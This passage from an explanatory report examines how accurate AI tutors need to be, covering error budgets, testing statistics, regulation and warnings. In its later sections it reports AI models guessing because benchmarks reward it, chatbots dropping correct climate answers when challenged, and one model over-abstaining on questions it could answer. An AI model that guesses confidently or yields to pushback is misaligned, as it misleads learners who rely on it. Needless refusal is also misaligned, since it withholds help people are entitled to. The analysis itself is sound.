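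The error rate must therefore be below about one in 14,700 messages, or 0.007%. At that rate, the pupil would encounter an average of 0.6 errors a year. LearnLM's minimum rate of about one in 720 is about 20 times too high.

The table shows how much this limit depends on the other inputs when the adoption share stays at 0.56. The last column gives the number of error-free messages needed to show that a tutor meets the limit.

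| Messages a year | Persistence share | Highest acceptable error rate | Error-free messages needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,750 | 0.1 | 1 in 4,900 | About 15,000 |
| 8,750 | 0.3 | 1 in 14,700 | About 44,000 |
| 8,750 | 0.5 | 1 in 24,500 | About 73,000 |
| 500 | 0.3 | 1 in 840 | About 2,500 |

LearnLM comes close to the limit for pupils who read 500 messages a year but misses the limit for heavy users by a wide margin. A cap on the error rate per message would treat both groups the same. A cap on false beliefs per pupil would let a school use a less accurate tutor, as long as each pupil used it sparingly.

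The same budget, one lasting false belief per ten adults, would allow errors in about 3% of answers to an adult who asks 20 health questions a year. Few people would accept that rate for advice about medicines, so a budget also has to depend on what the errors are about.

### Proving that a tutor meets the limit

Someone who reads 1,000 messages and finds no errors can conclude with 95% confidence only that the error rate is below 0.3%. This comes from the rule of three, a statistical shortcut: if N independent trials produce no errors, the error rate is below 3/N with 95% confidence.

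The rule follows from the earlier formula for meeting at least one error. The chance that N messages are all sound is (1 − ε)^N, which is close to e^(−εN) when ε is small. It falls to 5% when εN is about 3, so if the true error rate were higher than 3/N, N messages would all be sound less than 5% of the time.

Showing that a tutor's error rate is below one in 14,700 therefore takes about 44,000 (3 × 14,700) consecutive error-free messages. Even if the reviewers had checked all 3,617 of LearnLM's drafts and found no errors, they could have shown only that the rate was below about one in 1,200.

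A tutor that only just met the limit would almost always fail this test, because it would average three errors in 44,000 messages. A tutor would need an error rate of about one in 420,000 to have a 90% chance of passing. A test that allows some errors is fairer to good tutors but needs more messages, about 70,000 if it allows one error.

Five heavy users would generate 44,000 messages in a year, but checking them at 30 seconds each would take a teacher about 370 hours. A teacher who missed half of the errors would need to check twice as many messages to support the same conclusion. Schools that used the same tutor could share the work.

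The rule also assumes that errors are independent and that the test messages resemble the ones pupils will get. If a course has 200 topics, 44,000 messages include about 220 on each. Finding no errors among those 220 would show only that the tutor's error rate on that topic was below about 1.4%, so the tutor could still be unreliable on, say, correlation. Results for one version of a model may not hold for the next. If a company replaces its model every few months, a school might never finish testing one version before the next arrives.

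A limit is still useful despite these difficulties. A school can't prove that a tutor meets a limit of one error in 14,700 messages by reading a few hundred of them, but it can easily discover that a tutor exceeds the limit by a factor of 100. At that rate, about 0.7%, a sample of 500 messages would contain at least one error about 97% of the time.

### Weighting errors by severity

Google's engineers distinguish between failures that annoy users and failures that harm them. In their example, two faults in a contacts app might affect the same number of requests. If the app sometimes failed to show profile pictures, they would fix the problem quickly. If it showed one user's private contacts to another, they would consider it right to shut down the whole service while they dealt with the problem.

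Some wrong answers matter more than others. A mistake about the year a mathematician was born will probably never matter to a pupil. A mistake about a foundational idea, such as statistical significance, matters more because later lessons depend on that idea. A mistake about safety or legal rights can cause serious harm even when it concerns a single fact, such as a maximum dose or the deadline for appealing against an eviction.

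One way to include severity is to give each kind of error its own rate and a weight, w:

weighted number per user = n × a × p × (w₁ε₁ + w₂ε₂ + …)

Suppose trivial errors have a weight of 0.1, ordinary errors 1 and errors about foundational ideas 10. In 10,000 messages, one tutor makes 13 trivial errors and one ordinary one, for a weighted total of 2.3. Another makes two ordinary errors and three foundational ones, for a total of 32. The second tutor makes about a third as many errors, but its weighted total is about 14 times as high.

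The weights are value judgements, and a company that chose its own could make almost any tutor look safe. To avoid counting persistence twice, each weight should cover only the harm a false belief does while the student holds it. A foundational error may last longer because the student keeps using it, but that belongs in the persistence share. Ideally, each kind of error would also have its own values for a and p, but nobody has measured them.

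For errors that cause harm through a single action, the budget should leave out p. If one voter in 1,000 may believe a seriously wrong answer about how to vote, and each voter asks five questions, the rate of such errors must be below 0.001 / (5 × 0.56), or about one in 2,800. The chatbots tested before the November 2026 midterms gave seriously wrong answers 5.9% of the time, about 165 times that limit.

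Adding all errors into one total also lets a tutor make up for a dangerous answer by avoiding a hundred trivial mistakes. Separate limits for dangerous and ordinary errors prevent this. A school might tolerate a few ordinary errors each term but stop the tutor from covering a topic after a single dangerous one.

Utah has some practical experience of grading errors by severity. The state lets companies test AI under relaxed licensing rules, and one of them, Doctronic, uses AI to renew existing prescriptions. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, an update from about three months into the trial, reports that Doctronic graded the cases where its AI and the supervising clinicians disagreed. The grades ranged from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk". Doctronic did the grading itself, using a published scale. An independent grader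 would be more convincing, but officials still learn more from these grades than they would from a count of disagreements.

Thurgood's sample policy has another rule that would suit a tutor. If one incident uses more than 20% of the error budget, the team must investigate it and commit to fixing the cause. If the budget in Munich had been exactly the 167 faulty pieces of feedback, the exercise in which GPT-4 used the wrong table would have just passed that threshold, since it accounted for 34 of them. The rule identifies shared errors, which are the easiest to correct.

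### What to compare a tutor with

The budget of one false belief per ten pupils was only an example. People who try to justify a particular number usually compare the tutor with a human teacher, a textbook or no help at all, or argue for an absolute limit.

Holding an AI tutor to a human teacher's error rate seems reasonable because schools already accept that teachers make mistakes, and a false belief leaves a pupil no worse off if it came from a machine. A stricter standard could deny pupils a tutor more accurate than their own teacher. If Christodoulou's guess of one error per thousand messages is right for teachers, the limit of one in 14,700 is about 15 times stricter than what schools accept now.

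Nobody has measured teachers' error rate, so it cannot serve as the standard for AI tutors. Equal error rates would not mean equal harm either, because a model can repeat the same mistake to pupils in thousands of schools. Many schools will also use AI tutors alongside teachers, so pupils will get both sets of errors.

An AI tutor with a huge number of users resembles a publisher in some ways, which is a good argument for holding it to the standard of a textbook. Its owner can afford to have experts check the standard explanations and practice questions once for everyone. No More Marking's comparison with proofread textbooks works well for that material, but less well for replies to an individual pupil, which no textbook can give. A tutor that had to be as reliable as a textbook might have to stop answering unexpected questions, and answering them is a large part of its value. Another problem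 with the comparison is that nobody knows the error rate of textbooks.

Herklotz and colleagues compare having a tutor with having no individual feedback, which takes the tutor's benefits into account. In the LearnLM trial, the tutor corrected about 14 misconceptions for each false belief it would have created without supervision. A strict error limit might rule out such a tutor and leave pupils with more false beliefs overall.

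This standard is easy to meet. By the earlier estimate, LearnLM would still match written hints at an error rate of about 2%. A pupil who read 500 messages a year at that rate would see ten errors and keep about 1.7 false beliefs. The company would have no reason under this standard to fix even the errors that were easy to fix. Some pupils can also end up worse off when the average pupil benefits. "No help" may be the wrong comparison too, if the school could pay for a human tutor or a better textbook instead.

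An absolute limit needs no data on teachers or textbooks, and parents can understand it. It also suits dangerous errors, since a pharmacist's occasional mistakes don't excuse a chatbot that recommends an overdose. But the number is arbitrary, and the limit may encourage companies to define errors narrowly, which can greatly lower the measured rate.

A school can sensibly use more than one of these standards, because they suit different decisions. Whether to use a tutor at all should depend mainly on how it compares with what pupils would otherwise have. An absolute limit makes most sense for errors about safety and rights, where better maths scores could not make up for the possible harm. For ordinary errors, the school could start from the tutor's current error rate and expect it to fall each year, since nobody knows the right rate.

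### Ways to stay within the budget

For a heavy user, lasting false beliefs would have to fall 20-fold to get from LearnLM's rate to the example budget. This doesn't all have to come from better accuracy, since it would be enough to cut the error rate to a fifth and halve both the number of messages and the share of errors the user adopts. In practice the reduction may be smaller, because users check a more accurate tutor less.

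A tutor can make fewer claims by asking more questions. For example, asking "What does the order of these categories tell you?" avoids the risk of giving a wrong definition of an ordinal variable. But questions can also be faulty, as LearnLM's question about the highest common factor was, and the tutor can confirm a wrong answer when it judges the pupil's replies. A pupil who has never heard of ordinal variables can't work out the definition from questions alone, so the tutor eventually has to explain it.

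Checked source material limits what the tutor can get wrong. In another Utah trial, an AI system from Nolla Health prescribes creams and other topical treatments for acne. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), the company says the system uses photographs of the patient's face and structured clinical data, and can choose only from treatment plans approved beforehand. A school could similarly have teachers write and check 300 explanations and let the tutor choose among them.

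The tutor could still pick the wrong explanation, just as GPT-4 used the wrong table in Munich when the right one was available. But errors in prepared text are easier to find because many pupils see the same ones, though the tutor can no longer adapt its wording to what a particular pupil has misunderstood.

Having a person approve each message, as in the LearnLM trial, catches errors before the pupil sees them, but approving 8,750 messages at 30 seconds each would take 73 hours per pupil per year. A school with that much teacher time might prefer to use it for teaching. Because errors are rare, reviewers will probably also miss some of them.

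Reviewing messages after pupils have read them takes less work than reviewing them beforehand, because the teacher can check just a sample. It doesn't prevent a false belief from forming, but a teacher who finds an error the same evening can correct it the next day, before the pupil has learned anything that depends on it.

Li suggests withholding the chatbot until students know the basics, which would reduce both exposure and the adoption share. Metcalfe and Eich's red-word experiments give the suggestion some support, but waiting would leave beginners without help when they most need it. As a compromise, beginners could start with prepared explanations and move to open conversation later, topic by topic.

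If a tutor can detect when it is likely to be wrong, it can also warn the pupil or decline to answer in those cases.

### What the rules require

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy from systems it classes as high-risk, but sets no minimum figure. Article 15 requires providers to state in the instructions for use how accurate their systems are and how they measured this. In education, high-risk systems include those that decide admissions, evaluate learning outcomes, assess what level of education someone should receive or monitor tests for cheating. An AI tutor that marks work and uses the results to choose the next exercise would probably count as high-risk, but a general chatbot that a pupil asks for an explanation probably would not, even though it could leave the pupil with the same false belief.

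The Act originally set August 2026 as the starting date for these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them for systems of this kind until December 2027 at the latest.

The British education department's *Generative AI* product safety standards for schools and colleges in England, last updated in January 2026, contain no accuracy figure either. Under these standards, products should "consistently perform as intended", suppliers should support their claims with evidence, and developers should test new versions before release. A supplier could meet all of this with an error rate of 0.1% or 5%, depending on what it claimed.

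Several of the other standards would help a school stay within an error budget. Tutors should start with hints and show a full solution only after the pupil has made a genuine attempt. They should avoid flattery and "unjustified confidence", which would reduce sycophantic errors and might make pupils more willing to question an answer. Products should have default time limits, which the department included mainly to prevent emotional dependence but which would also limit how many errors a pupil sees. Products should also record prompts and responses. A school would need these records to measure the error rate and to find the pupils who received a wrong explanation.

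Utah's rules for AI prescriptions are more specific about checking. Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* that the state approved Nolla's service with three stages of physician review. For the first 100 patients, a doctor approves each prescription before the patient gets it. For the next 500, the AI issues prescriptions itself and a doctor reviews them daily. After that, a doctor reviews a sample every week. The trial is open only to adults, excludes severe acne and ends in October 2027.

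The first stage can detect only a fairly high error rate. A hundred correct prescriptions in a row would show that the rate was below 3%, and 500 would show that it was below 0.6%. That may well be enough for acne cream. Nolla says clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations in earlier use, so they may have disagreed with nearly one in 25.

Doctronic's renewals go through a longer version of the same process. Under Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), doctors check decisions for the first 250 patients in advance and for the next 1,000 afterwards, then review 5% to 10% of renewals each month. The benchmarks include how often doctors agree with the AI, but the list gives no pass mark.

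A third company, Legion, does have to meet a numerical standard. Its AI also handles prescription renewals, and must pass the patient to a human clinician if it detects signs such as suicidality or mania. Under the standard set by the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, the AI's decisions must match doctors' judgments on more than 98% of the first 250 requests, which doctors review in advance, and on more than 99% of the next 1,000, which they review afterwards. After that, there are random checks every month.

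Legion passes the first stage if doctors disagree with the AI on no more than four of 250 requests. With so few requests, luck plays a large part, and a system with a true disagreement rate of 3% would pass about one time in eight. The second stage is a much better test, and that system would almost certainly fail it.

An AI's rate of agreement with doctors is also not the same as its accuracy. Doctronic's proposal to the state cites a study of 500 urgent-care consultations in which the AI and the clinician gave the same leading diagnosis 81% of the time. Experts who reviewed the cases where the two differed judged the AI's performance better in 36.1% of them. Some disagreements are therefore the doctor's mistake, and a mistake they share counts as agreement. A school that measured its tutor by how often teachers approved its messages would likewise miss misconceptions that the teachers hold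 themselves.

Utah also relies on liability. The state's agreement with Nolla, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026), forbids the company from using its terms of service to escape responsibility for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's output. This gives Nolla a reason to avoid errors that patients will notice, such as when a cream burns their skin. Liability would be a weaker incentive for a tutoring company, because a pupil who doesn't know a belief is false has no reason to complain about it.

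## Telling users when an answer may be wrong

An AI system can warn users about possible errors by carrying a standing disclaimer, like ChatGPT's notice that it can make mistakes, or by marking a particular answer as doubtful. It can also abstain, which means declining to answer because it is not confident enough. A company can add a disclaimer without knowing which answers are wrong, but marking answers and abstaining work only if the system can distinguish its errors from its correct answers.

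### Disclaimers on every answer

ChatGPT's standard notice had no significant effect in Spearing and colleagues' first experiment, in which people read a misleading article about economics. A more insistent disclaimer may work slightly better. Bo, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Disclosures & Disclaimers*, tested one on 199 students in a database course at a Canadian university. Students answered a question about locking protocols, which stop people from overwriting one another's changes. They could then revise their answer with help from a GPT-4 tutor. For a randomly selected group, every reply from the tutor ended with a reminder to check it.

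The question was hard and the tutor often gave bad advice, so revising lowered the average mark. Students who saw the reminders lost 0.05 of a mark out of 1 on average, while the others lost 0.14. If the reminders did nothing, a gap at least this large would appear about 6% of the time, so this is weak evidence that they helped. Students who saw the reminders also wrote slightly longer messages, perhaps because they explained their thinking more fully.

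These students were already wary before the experiment, rating their trust in chatbots' accuracy at an average of 3.15 out of 7. Yet after using the tutor, they were almost a point more confident in their answers, which had become worse on average. Bo and colleagues recommend disclaimers as an easy precaution but warn that the effect may wear off. Their students saw the disclaimers during only one assignment, whereas Christodoulou's heavy user would see 8,750 a year.

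A warning can also change what learners do without helping them find errors. In *Warning About AI Fallibility Increases Help-Seeking in an Intelligent Tutoring System*, Nagashima, Hladký and Rief (2026) studied 252 pupils aged 12 and 13 at a school in Tokyo. The pupils practised simultaneous equations with help from a cartoon fox called Maddox. A pop-up message told one group that Maddox could make mistakes and that they should think critically about his guidance. The other group's message only asked them to read his guidance carefully.

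Pupils who saw the warning asked for 1.09 hints per step on average, compared with 0.75 in the other group. The groups did not differ reliably in how many mistakes they made or how long they took. The researchers had written all of Maddox's hints in advance, without errors, so the experiment could not show whether the warning helped pupils notice wrong hints. Many pupils missed the final test because classes were cancelled, so there are no results on learning.

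Oddly, pupils who had just read that Maddox could be wrong asked Maddox for more help. Nagashima and colleagues suggest that the pupils may have doubted a hint and wanted another to clarify it, or that the warning may have made them less sure of themselves. That loss of confidence would be unfortunate, because learners who doubt their own understanding are less likely to blame the tutor when an explanation seems strange.

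In the 2026 follow-up by Li and colleagues, learners adopted fewer wrong answers from the chatbot that always expressed uncertainty, but the effects on learning were mixed, and some learners used it less. A chatbot that expresses doubt about every answer gives learners no reason to distrust the wrong answers more than the right ones. Suppose a learner would normally believe every answer, but constant doubt makes them reject half at random. At the 7% error rate in Munich, for every 100 answers they would avoid three or four false beliefs and lose about 46 true ones.

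### Why rare errors make warnings hard

A warning on a particular answer can do better, but only if the system rarely gives one by mistake. Suppose that a detector, perhaps a second AI model, flags 80% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones. These figures are only an illustration. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, gives the share of its warnings that are correct:

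share of warnings that are correct = sε / (sε + f(1 − ε))

Here s is the share of wrong answers the detector flags, f is the share of right answers it flags, and ε is the error rate. The table applies the formula to 10,000 answers. Oumi measured the top error rate for Google's AI Overviews on hard questions, and the bottom one is LearnLM's minimum.

| Error rate | Wrong answers flagged | Right answers flagged | Warnings that are correct |
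|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 720 of 900 | 455 of 9,100 | 61% |
| 1% | 80 of 100 | 495 of 9,900 | 14% |
| 0.14% | 11 of 14 | 499 of 9,986 | 2% |

The detector is equally good in every row, but its warnings become less reliable as errors become rarer, because the number of false alarms hardly changes. So if a company makes its tutor more accurate and keeps the same detector, a larger share of the warnings will be false. The detector may also catch a smaller share of the remaining errors if the model makes those errors consistently, since many automatic methods miss consistent errors.

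At LearnLM's error rate, Christodoulou's heavy user would see about ten correct warnings and 437 false ones in a year, or one correct warning every three or four weeks and two or three false ones in every lesson.

These warnings are still somewhat informative. A flagged message is about 16 times as likely to be wrong as an average one, though the chance is only 2%. If checking a message takes two minutes, a person who checks only flagged messages will find an error about every hour and a half of checking, while someone who checks everything will find one every 24 hours. A teacher looking for faulty explanations might think that worthwhile, but a pupil doing homework probably would not.

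For half of its warnings to be correct at an error rate of 0.14%, the detector could flag only about one in 890 right answers, one forty-fifth as many as in the example. In general, the detector's false-alarm rate has to be about as low as the tutor's error rate.

Another option is to warn the user only when two detectors both flag an answer. If both had the same rates as before and their mistakes were unrelated, 26% of the warnings would be correct, but the pair would catch only 64% of the errors. In practice the gain would be smaller, because AI models tend to make the same mistakes.

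### What false alarms do to trust

People who keep checking warnings and finding nothing wrong are likely to stop checking, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. The visual search experiments suggest how this could happen with a chatbot. A user who checks warnings that are right 2% of the time is in much the same position as someone searching for rare targets. Looking up each flagged answer also gives the user regular feedback, and people shifted further towards answering "nothing there" in experiments that gave them feedback.

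Those experiments did not involve warnings, so they are indirect evidence. The 2026 study by Li and colleagues is more direct, because a chatbot that expresses doubt about everything flags every correct answer as possibly wrong. Li and colleagues concluded that expressions of doubt need to be more credible, and that designers must keep learners engaged even when they use the chatbot less.

Some users will reject every flagged answer. At LearnLM's error rate, they would give up about 45 correct messages for each wrong one they avoided.

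Warnings can also make the other answers look safer than they are. In the 9% example, 180 of the 8,825 answers without a warning would still be wrong. That error rate of about 2% is an improvement, but users may come to assume that an answer without a warning is correct. If they then stop checking those answers, they will believe a larger share of the remaining errors.

### How confident a chatbot is and how confident it sounds

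A flag divides answers into doubtful and not doubtful. A stated confidence level can tell the user more if it is calibrated, meaning that answers given with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. This would particularly suit novices, who can understand a percentage even if they cannot judge the explanation. Several students in the Canadian database course asked for stated confidence levels.

A model can be well calibrated without being accurate. For example, a model that is always wrong and always reports 0% confidence is perfectly calibrated. A user could safely ignore its answers, but it would not be much help.

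Words such as "probably" are harder to interpret than percentages. *Lost in Translation* (Wilkinson, 2026) gives the example of a customer who asks a company's chatbot whether a refund will arrive by Friday and is told that this is "likely", which may mean an 80% chance. An anxious customer may hear a soft "yes" and feel misled when the money doesn't come, even though the chatbot's estimate allowed for one late refund in five. A student who reads that an explanation is "likely" correct could misunderstand it in the same way, but no later event would show the student whether the explanation was right.

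Even so, admitting doubt does seem to affect how much people rely on an answer. Bo and colleagues cite *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, a 2024 experiment in which expressions of doubt made people rely less on unreliable answers. First-person wording worked better than impersonal wording.

A company that shows users a percentage must also choose which measure of confidence to display. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, compared four measures in the same conversations with small open models, including the confidence the model stated, the probability it assigned to the words of its answer, and the probability it gave when asked whether the answer was true. In one model, Qwen2.5-7B, stated confidence fell as the user sent more messages, even when accuracy stayed the same. On the same messages, the probability assigned to the answer's words often rose. A student could therefore see confidence in the same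 answer fall or rise, depending on which of these two measures the company displayed.

Larger models may be more consistent than the ones Tran tested. But a model can be wrong even when its training data supports high confidence. If most textbooks in that data misdefine statistical significance, the wrong definition will appear often, with nothing to mark it as doubtful. A confidence score will therefore do little to protect students from mistakes that experts commonly make.

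### When to decline to answer

A system with a calibrated confidence score can use it to decide whether to answer at all. Suppose that a right answer is worth 1 point, a wrong one costs k points and declining is worth nothing. If the chance of being right is c, the average value of answering is:

c − k(1 − c)

This is above zero only when c is greater than k/(1 + k). If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, k is 1 and the system should answer when it is more than 50% confident. The threshold rises to 90% if a wrong answer does nine times as much harm, and to 99% if it does 99 times as much.

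The right value of k depends on the question. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the weight limit of a lift. A tutor might reasonably use a low k for the year a mathematician was born and a high k for the definition of an ordinal variable, because later lessons build on the definition.

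The threshold also depends on what the user does after the system declines. If a student opens a textbook and finds the answer, declining has some value, d, and the threshold becomes (k + d)/(1 + k). With k at 9 and d at 0.5, it rises from 90% to 95%. If the student gives up instead, d is negative, and at −0.5 the threshold falls to 85%. The tutor should therefore take slightly more risk with a student who has no other source of help.

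A tutor can abstain when it is unsure and still rarely refuse to help. If a well-calibrated tutor has an average error rate of 0.14% and uses the 90% threshold, every message it withholds has at least a 10% chance of being wrong. Withheld messages can therefore make up at most 1.4% of the total, or about one in 71, because a larger share would by itself push the average error rate above 0.14%. At least a tenth of the withheld messages would have been wrong, which is much better than the separate detector, whose warnings are correct only 2% of the time.

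This result doesn't hold if the model is poorly calibrated. If a model reports 95% confidence on questions that it gets right only 80% of the time, it will answer them when the threshold is 90%. With k = 9, each of those answers scores −1 point on average, so the model would score higher by not answering.

A model can also decline too often. When Tran gave Qwen2.5-7B the option to abstain, it declined 94% of the questions it had answered wrongly twice in a row, but also 62% of those it had answered correctly both times. If 9% of its answers were wrong and these shares held, it would have answered correctly about 87% of the questions it declined to answer for a student.

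### Tests that reward guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that AI models guess partly because the usual tests reward guessing. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". With no penalty for a wrong answer (k = 0), a model should answer however unsure it is, just as a student should guess in an exam marked this way. Companies use these scores to develop and choose models, so they end up favouring models that guess when unsure.

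In one of the paper's examples, the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

Part of the problem starts earlier, when a model learns from text to predict the next word. Kalai and colleagues show that some errors would occur even if the text contained no mistakes. For example, if 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, we should expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong before any further training. Models seldom get the capitals of countries wrong, because the text mentions them repeatedly. Later training can teach a model to admit that it doesn't know a birthday, but developers have less reason to do this if the admission scores no better than a wrong date.

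OpenAI's research summary *Why language models hallucinate* compares two of the company's 2025 models on SimpleQA. The older one, o4-mini, was right on 24% of questions, wrong on 75% and declined to answer 1%. The newer one, GPT-5-thinking-mini, was right on 22%, wrong on 26% and declined to answer 52%. The older model would rank first on accuracy, although it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers. If each right answer added one point and each wrong answer subtracted one, the scores would be −51 for the older model and −4 for the newer one per 100 questions. The newer model was clearly better, but more than half of the answers it gave were wrong, so it still guessed too often.

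The 2026 paper tested four leading models on the same 4,326 questions in February 2026. The researchers also tried a simple way to reduce errors, in which each model answered twice and declined to answer if it judged that its two answers disagreed. The percentages in the table are calculated from the published scores and may be off by a point because of rounding.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right, with the check | Wrong, with the check | Declined, with the check |
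|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 28 | 1 | 61 | 9 | 30 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 44 | 7 | 42 | 14 | 44 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 47 | 4 | 36 | 15 | 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 30 | 33 | 34 | 20 | 46 |

Without the check, three of the models hardly ever declined to answer. Claude Opus 4.5 declined a third of the questions, but 45% of the answers it gave were wrong. SimpleQA's questions are deliberately hard, so these error rates are much higher than people would see in ordinary use.

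For Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, the check removed about two-thirds of the wrong answers and one in seven of the right ones. This is somewhat worse than the illustrative detector, which caught 80% of errors and flagged 5% of right answers. On easier questions, such as school mathematics, a model would probably contradict itself less often when it was right, so the check would raise fewer false alarms.

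The check made all four models more trustworthy but lowered their accuracy scores. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell from 71% to 61%, while its share of wrong answers fell from 28% to 9%. A company that advertises accuracy would therefore have a reason to leave the check out.

Kalai and colleagues propose adding the scoring rule to the questions in existing tests, so that a model can guess when wrong answers carry no penalty and decline when the penalty is high. With one exception, the models declined more often as the required confidence rose, but they still answered too often. When the penalty was nine points, a model should have answered only if it was more than 90% confident. Without the check, all four models scored below zero, which means that more than 10% of the answers each gave were wrong. They also scored below zero when the penalty was three points, so they would have done better by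 declining every question.

A later model seems to have had the same weakness. Live in the Future, a technology website, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, set a record on AA-Omniscience, a test of knowledge, by answering 57% of questions correctly. But when it did not know the answer, it gave a wrong one nearly nine times out of ten. Some of the stronger models released since then may be better calibrated.

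Better tests would not solve everything, because people rarely tell a chatbot how much a mistake would harm them, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. A school could do this for its pupils by putting the penalty for a wrong answer in the tutor's standing instructions, with a higher penalty for topics that later lessons depend on. The February tests suggest that this would make the tutor more cautious, but not cautious enough.

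### Asking the chatbot again

A user who sees a warning needs a way to find out whether the answer is wrong. Asking again is the easiest way, but it rarely corrects an error that the model makes consistently. Tran tested 81 questions that Qwen2.5-7B had answered wrongly twice in a row. Asking several more times corrected two of them, and starting a new chat corrected none. Telling the model the right answer corrected 75% to 95%, depending on the wording, but novices can't do this because they don't know the right answer. Two more experiments with four models gave similar results.

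Users can still expose an error by repeating a question, if the answers vary. In Full Fact's ten-week test, for example, one model stopped giving a coherent answer. Someone who got different answers on Sunday and Monday would know that something was wrong, though not which answer to believe.

Arguing with the chatbot is worse than asking again. Bot Mutiny's *Chatbots can change correct climate answers when challenged* (2026) describes a report by UNESCO and University College London. In one experiment, researchers got correct answers about the climate from 15 models and then repeatedly disputed those answers. Every model eventually accepted some of the false claims, though not every model changed every answer. A novice can therefore learn little from whether a chatbot changes its answer, because it may abandon a correct answer or keep a wrong one.

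When Tran gave models one sentence from a search, the sentence corrected 67% to 76% of their persistent errors if it contained the right answer, and at most 12% if it did not. Giving the model the relevant line of a textbook should therefore help a student more than questioning it further, though the student could also take the answer directly from the book.

### Warnings that a novice can use

A novice who is told "This answer may be wrong" still can't tell which part is wrong or how to check it. A useful warning names the doubtful point and suggests a check the user can do. For example, LearnLM once implied that the highest common factor of 6 and 9 might be 2. A warning could suggest dividing both numbers by 2. A pupil who doesn't yet understand highest common factors can still see that 9 does not divide evenly by 2.

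Users could check for many other errors in the earlier studies in a similar way. In the Munich mock exam, GPT-4 took its figures from the wrong table. If a message had named the table it used, students could have compared it with the one in the question. An adult who asks about cold remedies can look for the word "paracetamol" on both packets. Neither check requires the user to know the answer already.

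Some of the mistakes Full Fact found in its test were about which part of the United Kingdom a rule covers. A warning such as "These rules are for England, and Scotland has different ones" would work well for these, because users know which country they live in. Other answers gave outdated information as current. A date would help with those, especially with a link to the official page.

A short, specific check also reduces the time lost to false alarms. At LearnLM's error rate, the illustrative detector gives about 46 warnings for each real error. Checking 46 messages takes about an hour and a half at two minutes each, but only about 11 minutes at 15 seconds each. A pupil could do that over a few weeks without much trouble, although most of the warnings would still be false alarms.

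Li and colleagues found that learners were better at detecting errors that involved logical fallacies when the chatbot gave shorter answers. A reader can find a contradiction more easily in three sentences than in three paragraphs. If GPT-4's answer in Munich had been shorter, a student might have noticed more easily that it showed one formula for chi-squared and explained another. But shorter answers did not make learners use other resources more, and they would probably not help with the muddled account of ordinal variables. That account did not contradict itself, so a student would have had to compare it with another source to find the error.

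Students in the Canadian course wanted links to the textbook or to specific course materials, which would make such a comparison quicker. But the linked page has to support the answer, and the pages linked in Google's AI Overviews often did not. A novice who reads a page that doesn't support the answer may conclude that a correct answer is wrong, or assume that the page confirms the answer because the chatbot cited it.

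Answers about public services can link to official government information. The Open Data Institute, a British organisation, tested 11 models with more than 22,000 questions and answers about government services, based on information from the government's website, gov.uk. The models' answers were highly inconsistent. Elena Simperl, the institute's director of research, called for openness about uncertainty and for answers that keep closely to official sources.

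To write a useful warning, a system first has to identify which part of its answer is doubtful. One way is to compare two answers to the same question. If the answers differ on whether ordinal categories have an order, an AI tutor can tell the student to look that up. The comparison will miss a mistake that appears in both answers.

Sometimes a novice has no way to check an answer. A first-term student can't tell whether an explanation of Pearson's correlation coefficient is sound by trying it on an example, and may not understand the textbook's version either. The tutor should then pass the question to a teacher. If a class of 30 used the tutor as heavily as Christodoulou imagines, a well-calibrated tutor with LearnLM's error rate that passed on messages when it was less than 90% confident in its answer would send the teacher at most about 105 a week. At 30 seconds each, these would take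 the teacher less than an hour. Mistakes the tutor made with high confidence would still reach the students.
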